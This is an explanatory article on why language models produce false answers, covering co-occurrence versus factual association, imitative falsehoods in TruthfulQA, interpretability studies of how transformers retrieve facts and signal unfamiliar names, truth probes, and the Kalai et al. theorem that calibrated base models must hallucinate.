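Another version of the test is closer to the 1492 question because the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it only 11% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose the most famous name 34% of the time and each of the two obscure names about 27%. Fame therefore made a fairly small difference, and the bias against "None of the above" made a much larger one. In the toy model's terms, a name seems to earn more points for being a name than for being well known. But the models varied widely. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%.

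### Co-occurrence and usable facts

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may have learned a fact, or only that these words tend to appear together. To tell the two apart, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models facts they could not have seen before. The researchers invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For instance, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

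They wrote up these facts in two ways. The "narrative" text stated each one directly, in ten different wordings. The "referencing" text never put the answer right after the question. For example, a passage might state that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear equally often with France there, so counting words does not help to predict the final "green". To predict it, the model has to connect Paris with the capital of France.

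The researchers then trained existing models further on one text or the other. Llama 3 8B got these scores:

| Task | Example | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
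| Two-step question | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two versions of the model perform the same on the simple question. They differ only when they have to use the fact in another way, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by a true factual association. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better on the two-step questions after narrative training, scoring 35.0%, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

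The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Zhang and colleagues undid the new training a few layers at a time to see which abilities disappeared. The simple answers depended mainly on the middle layers after narrative training, but on the lowest third, nearest the input, after referencing training. Multiple-choice answers also depended on the lowest third.

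This suggested a way to improve learning from ordinary text. Once a model can predict the narrative sentences from co-occurrence, its loss is about as low as it can go, so further training has little to correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier values and trained the model on the same text again. Llama 3 8B's score on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% it reached with referencing text. Referencing text also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 61.3% to 74.6%.

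Objecting to the 1492 question is a two-step task because it requires combining the year in the question with the date of the country's founding. A model could thus complete "The United States declared independence in" correctly and still be unable to use the date. But the work by Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence that this happened in GPT-3, because they studied new facts that models learned from a few repetitive sentences. The founding of the United States appears in the training text in many forms, some of which must resemble the referencing passages, and that may be enough for a model to learn it in a usable form.

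### What happens to "not"

The same experiment included a test of negation. For each new fact, Zhang and colleagues calculated two ratios, here using Copperton as the example:

- **Comparison ratio:** the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of another city in the same place.
- **Negation ratio:** the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

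A model that has learned the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. After narrative training, the comparison ratio was high, but the negation ratio was close to one, meaning that adding "not" barely changed the probability of "Copperton". Elazar and colleagues give a similar example from an older model, which completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

Quanta Magazine (2023) attributes such errors to how models learn meaning. A model can learn something about "rose" from its frequent appearance near "flower", but "not" can appear near almost anything, so the article concludes that learning "not" from associations is impossible. That may be true of simple word counts, but it is too strong a claim about language models, since the models Zhang and colleagues trained on referencing text did distinguish "is" from "is not".

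Insensitivity to "not" could also affect what a model learns from corrections. A page that debunks a myth has to repeat it, so it often puts the same words together as a page that spreads it. If a model mainly learns which words go together, the correction might strengthen the myth. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because their training text contained only positive statements and the "not" came in the prompt. But the possibility is one reason to doubt that adding more text would be enough. Nora Kassner, who worked on the study with Elazar, told Quanta that training data is partly to blame for models' trouble with negation and that more of it won't necessarily help.

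### Falsehoods that people repeat

Sometimes a model gives a false answer because people often write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions designed to elicit them, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, a common but false belief.

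This differs from the 1492 error. Hardly anyone has ever claimed that Columbus was president, so the model produces that false answer by combining separate associations. On TruthfulQA questions, it can repeat a falsehood that is already in its training text. The knuckle answer is therefore more like the earlier example of pages that give Sydney as Australia's capital.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human score was 94%, from a single participant who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. Lin and colleagues counted any answer that avoided a false statement as true, including "I have no comment". Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

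Larger models usually did worse. These are the results for four sizes of GPT-3 with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column changes little after the first row. The larger models gave fewer true answers, mostly because fewer of their answers were true but empty. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied only "You smash a mirror." The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. So the large models made more false claims, but the small ones had no better information about mirrors.

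The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions might have exaggerated the trend. They first tried many of them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote another 380 without testing them. On those, the largest model did slightly better than the next largest, but both still did worse than the two smallest. The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to select questions, also got worse overall as they grew, from 43.6% true answers at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at six billion.

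Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions was not the problem. The most likely explanation is that larger models had learned the training text better, including its myths.

The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and three families improved with size again, at least among their largest members:

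- **InstructGPT**, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions
- **Gopher**, a model with 280 billion parameters whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources
- **An early Anthropic model**, which its developers had trained to behave as if its prompt always asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers

Scores improved slowly with model size. Extending InstructGPT's trend in a straight line gave only 48% on a multiple-choice version of the test even at 10²⁰ parameters, although Lin and colleagues expected actual progress to be faster. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, did best on the full questions but still scored well below humans.

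Anthropic's model provides the clearest comparison. Without the extra training, it became less truthful with size, just as GPT-3 had.

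## How the network retrieves an answer

Word counts can help predict which answers a model will give, but they don't show how it arrives at them. To find out, researchers change numbers inside a network while it completes a sentence and see how this affects the prediction. They have mostly studied short prompts with a known answer, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In these experiments, real networks seem to work much like the toy model with its added scores, although they have more parts and can do things the toy model can't.

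### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 XL, the full-size GPT-2, has 48 layers. For each token in the text, the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out representing just the token and its position. Each layer then adds two contributions to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention + feed-forward

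Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, and copies information mainly from those with high weights. The feed-forward part of the layer works on one position at a time, adding information stored in the network's parameters. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

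Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers can estimate how much a single attention head raised or lowered the score of a particular word.

Information also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vector at "Needle" contains no information from the words that follow. It would be the same if the sentence went on to give the tower's height or name its architect.

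### Looking up the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. **Clean run:** the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector along the way.
2. **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
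3. **Restored run:** they add the same noise but put back one of the saved vectors, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried important information.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

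Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject as soon as its name is complete. To test this, they rewrote part of one such layer to give the model a new "fact", such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, 99.8% of the edits worked. Later research weakened this evidence by finding that edits can also succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact.

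In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains. They applied the network's final step early, converting the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a block of early feed-forward layers lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

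Only some of these words correspond to facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The Wikipedia comparison can't show which words do, because it only checks whether a word occurs in text about the subject.

### Extracting one attribute

The network makes its prediction at the last token, so the relevant information has to reach that position. Geva and colleagues traced its path by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the predicted answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, in later layers than for the relation.

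The process for a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" therefore has three steps:

1. Early and middle layers add many associations to the vector at the end of "Beats Music".
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use the relation to extract a matching attribute from the subject's vector, in this case "Apple".

The third step involves real selection. When the researchers observed an extraction, the chosen word had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and attention moved it to first place. They observed extractions for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, so almost a third of its answers must have come about in some less obvious way.

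A network that can use the relation to pick one attribute out of a thousand does more than repeat whatever most often appears with the subject. But Geva's team studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so these results don't explain why a network sometimes picks the wrong attribute.

### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, offer a possible explanation. They studied Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it added to the score of each candidate answer, and whether that support came from the subject or the relation. They found four kinds of contributions:

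- **Subject heads** use mainly the subject. For the Colosseum, they support words like "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** use mainly the relation. They support many countries, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** use both.
- **Feed-forward layers** support many answers of the requested type.

"Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation add to its score. Most of the parts could not have produced the answer alone.

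Subject heads stay active even when the question is about a different attribute of the subject. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still added support for "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire. They also found that many of the model's top-ranked words fit only the subject or only the relation.

Normally the correct answer still has the highest total. But as in the toy model, a strong enough link to one part of the question can win on its own. GPT-2's answer that Janet Yellen appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve is what we would expect if "chair of the Federal Reserve" added more to her name than "appoints" added to any other answer. (Nobody has traced that particular answer through the network.)

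Addition is even less reliable when the right and wrong answers are of the same type. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a relation head would support cities in general. It may favor some cities over others, but in nearly the same way for every person. Whether Honolulu scores higher than Chicago therefore depends mostly on the parts that use his name, and Chicago is also strongly associated with him.

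The evidence for this additive account comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, limited to prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which could help those models avoid such mistakes.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual prompts, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In 1,406 cases the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and they classified these errors as "associated hallucinations", meaning that the model relied on something it had learned about the subject. The other 7,381 errors depended less on the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about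 a person names Portland as her birthplace.

Inside the network, the associated errors looked almost the same as correct answers. The subject's vector was about equally strong, and the same layers were important. Part of this similarity is due to the sorting, because Cheang and colleagues had selected these errors for relying on attention to the subject. However, they found the same pattern when they disturbed the vectors at the subject and the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting.

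Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest. A model must have learned something about a subject to make this kind of mistake.

### What the year does

A question about a president usually depends on the year as well. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched for attention heads that matter for prompts like "In 2009, the name of the president of South Korea was" but not for facts that stay the same, such as the number of sides of a triangle. They found one or two of these "temporal heads" in each of three small tuned models. To test them, they set the heads' output to zero and measured performance again:

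| Model | Heads switched off | Year-specific facts | Unchanging facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The fact scores are based on the percentage probability of the correct answer, and the trivia score measures overlap with reference answers. Only the year-specific scores fell substantially. With the heads switched off, Llama 2 often favored someone who had been president in a different year. Park and colleagues could also correct a mistake by adding a temporal head's output from other prompts, which in one example changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

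The heads were also active, though more weakly, when the prompt replaced the numeral "2004" with "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

Even so, the models kept 73–88% of their original scores on year-specific facts, so other parts of the network must also use the year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) identified two routes in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. One of their examples is Cristiano Ronaldo, who played soccer for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020.

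In the first route, the year changes the subject's vector. When the researchers copied this vector from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another year, the score of the first year's answer rose, the score of the second year's answer fell, and the scores of other years' answers hardly changed. In the second route, attention carries the year directly to the last token, where feed-forward layers raise the score of the answer that fits the year. The effects of the two routes add together.

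Both studies suggest that a year also adds support for some stored candidates over others. GPT-3's answers of William Penn for 1700 and Elizabeth I for 1600 are consistent with this. It could also help explain why GPT-3 gave names without pointing out the false premise, since a mechanism can favor one candidate over another without checking whether any of them is valid.

But neither study shows what happens when no valid answer exists. Park and colleagues tested years around the turn of the millennium, and Niwa and colleagues used only prompts about 2010 to 2020 that the models had answered correctly. We don't know whether temporal heads would respond to 1492 at all, or whether switching them off would change "Columbus" to "Washington". Research on attention heads tied to false premises addresses this question more directly.

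Word order might matter too. Niwa's team put the year before the subject in its prompts, so the year could affect the subject's vector. In "Who was president of the United States in 1492?", the year comes last. Information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector at "United States" is the same whether the question ends in 1492 or 1992. The network has to combine the country and the year at a later token, a case that Niwa's team did not test.

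### Familiar names and the "can't answer" signal

Later models often decline to answer when they lack a fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", units that each become active in certain contexts. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or sports. They used the copy to form hypotheses, then tested these on the original model.

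In one comparison, a user asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball." When the user asked the same question about Michael Batkin, the model apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

In the Batkin case, some features favored naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, so the model declined. The latter seem to be active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and unfamiliar names activate them further. Jordan's name activates other features that represent known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer.

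To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

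The default can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then produced a plausible paper from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

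The 1492 question could go wrong in a similar way. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a false premise, so they may well contribute to answers like "There was no president". But the United States and its presidents are very familiar subjects, and that familiarity might suppress these features. Lindsey's team did not test such a question. The examples in their paper are selected successes, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

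The default depends heavily on the conversation format. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball", much as a base model might. The researchers attribute its more cautious behavior in conversation to tuning.

Tuning does not seem to have created the whole mechanism, though. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals for known and unknown names in the base versions of Gemma 2. They tested basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

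The same features also affected the tuned versions. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, and far fewer when they removed it. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that tuning repurposed an existing signal.

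In the base model, this signal appears to control the strength of recall. The heads that extract attributes attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced their attention even to known names. A base model can therefore represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer with a guess, because the signal doesn't make "I don't know" a likely continuation. A model can also recognize a name without having the requested fact. "United States" and "Christopher Columbus" would presumably both count as known.

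### Signals of truth that do not reach the answer

A network might also contain information about whether an answer is true. Researchers often look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's internal vectors.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for each attention head of LLaMA 7B, a base model, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe classified 83.3% of new examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also report that probes judged answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered questions. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because judging a finished answer is easier than producing one.

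The researchers then shifted the output of the 48 most promising heads in the direction associated with true answers while the model was writing. Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, improved from 32.5% to 65.1% on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. When the shift was too large, the model increasingly replied "I have no comment". In a separate comparison on base LLaMA, with only a few training questions, the method raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%.

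Li and colleagues also applied the same shift, without adjusting it, to multiple-choice versions of two other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The direction seems to reflect something broader than TruthfulQA's myths, but most of the benefit did not carry over to the other tests.

More recent work supports the view that models encode facts that they don't output. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues, compared scores based on a model's internal vectors with the probabilities the model assigned to the same answers. The internal scores revealed about 40% more knowledge, in relative terms. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarizes the study as showing that a model can rank the correct answer first internally and still consistently fail to produce it.

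*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which investigators watch for a suspect's reaction to the true detail among several decoys. Dingeto used a probe to look for signs that a model recognized one of the possible answers to a question. Across eight models, the probe identified the recognized answer with 70–87% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. After Dingeto used a procedure to remove the knowledge from a model, the signal fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer.

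Some of this "hidden" knowledge may already be visible in the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half of them did not follow. Yet the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions. Correcting the model's strong bias toward "YES" with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

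Cammarata's prompt may have helped GPT-3 object to nonsense in a similar way, by offsetting a bias toward answering. But such a bias can't fully explain the results of Gekhman's team, who compared the internal scores with probabilities as well as finished answers. Villuri and colleagues also studied logic, where a model can work out the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

A probe may detect how true answers tend to be worded rather than whether they are correct. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write full answers, a simple program that looks at ten visible properties of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe can.

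This makes some very high scores hard to interpret. Researchers often rate a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports scores of 0.904 to 1.000 on four sets of questions and statements, including TruthfulQA. By the same measure, the best general "uncertainty" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in a small tuned Gemma model scored 0.73.

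Results from Cheang and colleagues suggest that how well probes detect an error depends heavily on its type. Their probes on Llama 3 8B scored 0.91–0.93 at separating correct answers from errors that did not depend much on the subject, but only 0.58–0.69 for associated errors, which did. The answer's probability was no help with associated errors, scoring 0.49. The researchers conclude that the probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, which it does both when it correctly states that Obama studied in Chicago and when it wrongly states that he was born there.

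If a model answers "Columbus" because it has learned his connection with 1492, a probe might well misclassify this as successful recall. This is a guess, because Cheang's team studied associations with people and other subjects, not dates, and all their prompts had a correct answer.

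## Why accurate training still produces false answers

A base model would make false statements even if its training text contained no mistakes. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, proves a lower limit on how often this happens. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

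### Telling valid statements from errors

The proof connects generating statements to a yes/no test of whether a statement is a valid output. Half the statements in the test come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible false statements.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

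generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- **Generation error rate:** the probability that a statement the model produces is false.
- **Test error rate:** the share of the yes/no questions that the model gets wrong.
- **Valid statements ÷ errors:** how many possible statements of each kind there are. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), so for birthdays this is 1/364, or about 0.3%.
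- **δ (delta):** a measure of poor calibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the source. If the two match, δ is zero.

A model can fail the test in two ways. The first is to accept a false statement, which means giving it a probability above the threshold. Each false statement's share of the test is half the threshold, so the model generates any false statement it accepts at least twice as often as that statement appears in the test.

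A model can also reject a true statement by giving it a probability below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the source. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold also make up 20% of its output. Almost all of that 20% is false, because few true statements fall below the threshold and each has a tiny probability.

For example, suppose a model only states birthdays, for 1,000 people who come up equally often, and its training text gives correct dates for 800 of them. A well-trained model gives each of those 800 birthdays a probability of 1 in 1,000. It has no information about the other 200 people's birthdays, so it divides each person's 1 in 1,000 evenly over 365 days, which gives each date a probability of 1 in 365,000. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The unseen dates fall just below it, and the model rejects all 200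 of the true birthdays it has not seen.

Those birthdays make up 20% of the true half of the test, so the test error rate is 10%. The formula gives a minimum generation error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20%, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

Every date in that training text was correct. The model's errors are about the 200 people the text left out, and checking the other 800 dates more carefully would add no information about those 200. Vempala said in a talk on the paper that a model that can't "distinguish valid from invalid" will hallucinate.

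### Facts that appear only once

Nobody has a list of the facts that real training text leaves out, but we can estimate how many there are using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and ten of them are the only one of their species in the record. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 10%. This is because each of the 100 birds was equally likely to come last, and the last bird would have been a new species only if it was one of those ten.

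Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first posted in 2023. They showed that for "arbitrary" facts, which a model can't work out from anything else in its training text, a calibrated model makes errors at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training.

The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and the answer "I don't know". It defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

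The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others never appear. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while a less famous person's might appear only in an obituary, and many people have no obituary in the training text. The model doesn't necessarily get the birthdays that appear once wrong, and it may have memorized all of them.

The full bound subtracts a few terms from the singleton rate. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

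error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. The simple estimate of 20% is therefore most accurate for very large collections.

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. Such a model could memorize every answer in its training text. On other questions, it would decline to answer as often as the text does and otherwise guess at random. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve, but only for arbitrary facts. Someone's name may give a clue to their birthplace, and a model that uses such clues can do better than random guessing.

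### The price of always declining

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements. This is consistent with the formula, because such a model would be badly calibrated and its δ would be large. It would also do badly at predicting text, which is the task it is trained on in pretraining.

Pretraining favors guessing when a model has not seen a person's birthday, because obituaries nearly always give a date and almost never contain the words "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 5.9 when the text gives the date. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5.

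Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect a small δ. If δ is not zero, one can lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Pretraining should therefore find this adjustment, as long as the model is flexible enough to make such a simple change.

Base models have mostly been well calibrated when tested, meaning that the probabilities they give their answers roughly match how often those answers are correct. This was true of GPT-2's most confident answers, and OpenAI found it was true of the base version of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

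But good calibration isn't enough to determine which answers a model should withhold. A weather forecaster who every day gives the year's average chance of rain is calibrated, as Kalai and Vempala point out, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model that is 75% sure of every answer and gets 75% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

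*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by having it decline to answer when its confidence is low would mean discarding 52% of its correct answers. A developer who wants fewer false statements may have to give up many true ones, unless the model gets better at telling them apart.

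### Why 1492 needs another explanation

Birthdays are arbitrary, but the answer to "Who was president of the United States in 1492?" follows from facts, such as the country's founding, that appear far too often in the training text to be singletons. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no statistical reason" for language models to hallucinate on systematic facts, as opposed to arbitrary ones. If "systematic" includes facts that follow from well-known dates, their theorem gives no reason to expect this error.

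The general inequality still applies because it covers errors of every kind. It implies that a model that can't distinguish "Columbus was president in 1492" from a valid answer will sometimes produce such statements. But it doesn't explain why a model that has learned the relevant dates would fail to make that distinction. Kalai and colleagues list several other causes of error, two of which could apply here.

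One cause of false answers is a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the necessary distinction or hasn't learned it well. The simplest example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them alike. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

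In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. The failure to compare dates in the 1492 case may be a similar weakness.

The other possible cause is distribution shift, which occurs when a question differs from those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. In most questions that compare weights, one item is heavier, just as most questions about who was president have a president as the answer.

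Calibration also does little to prevent errors on rare questions, because δ is a total over all questions. If a model gave Columbus a probability of 87%, as in the toy model, but only one question in a million were like this, δ would hardly change. A calibrated model can therefore be very confident in the false answer "Columbus". By contrast, a calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should give every date a probability of about 1 in 365, so its low confidence shows that it is guessing.

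The prompt is a third possible cause. The proof assumes that the training text contains valid responses to the same kinds of prompts that users will write, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. The contrast between Lacker's results and Cammarata's is good evidence that the prompt contributed to GPT-3's errors.

### Objections to the theorem

Some critics doubt that arbitrary facts explain most hallucinations. *Paper close reading*, a forum post from April 2026, raises this doubt and questions how the theory applies to real models, given their limited capacity. It also notes that people use "hallucination" for reasoning mistakes, such as a sign error in solving a quadratic equation, which have little to do with missing facts.

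The post's author had read only the abstract and introduction, and the rest of the paper partly addresses these points. Its inequality covers any kind of error, and its discussion of poor models deals with limited capacity. But the best-known result, the 20% rule, does apply only to arbitrary facts, and the paper does not measure what share of real errors involve them.

The same post reports results for the birthday question with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. DeepSeek's current model invented a date three times in a row, even with its reasoning mode on, but declined when the prompt explicitly offered that option. These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple program that would never hallucinate because it looks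 up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know".

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim instead that every possible language model must hallucinate. Their main proof lists all models and all questions, then defines the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. This shows that no model can be right about every imaginable set of facts. However, the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure whenever another answer is correct, so it doesn't refute the database example. It also doesn't estimate how often a model would be wrong about the actual world.

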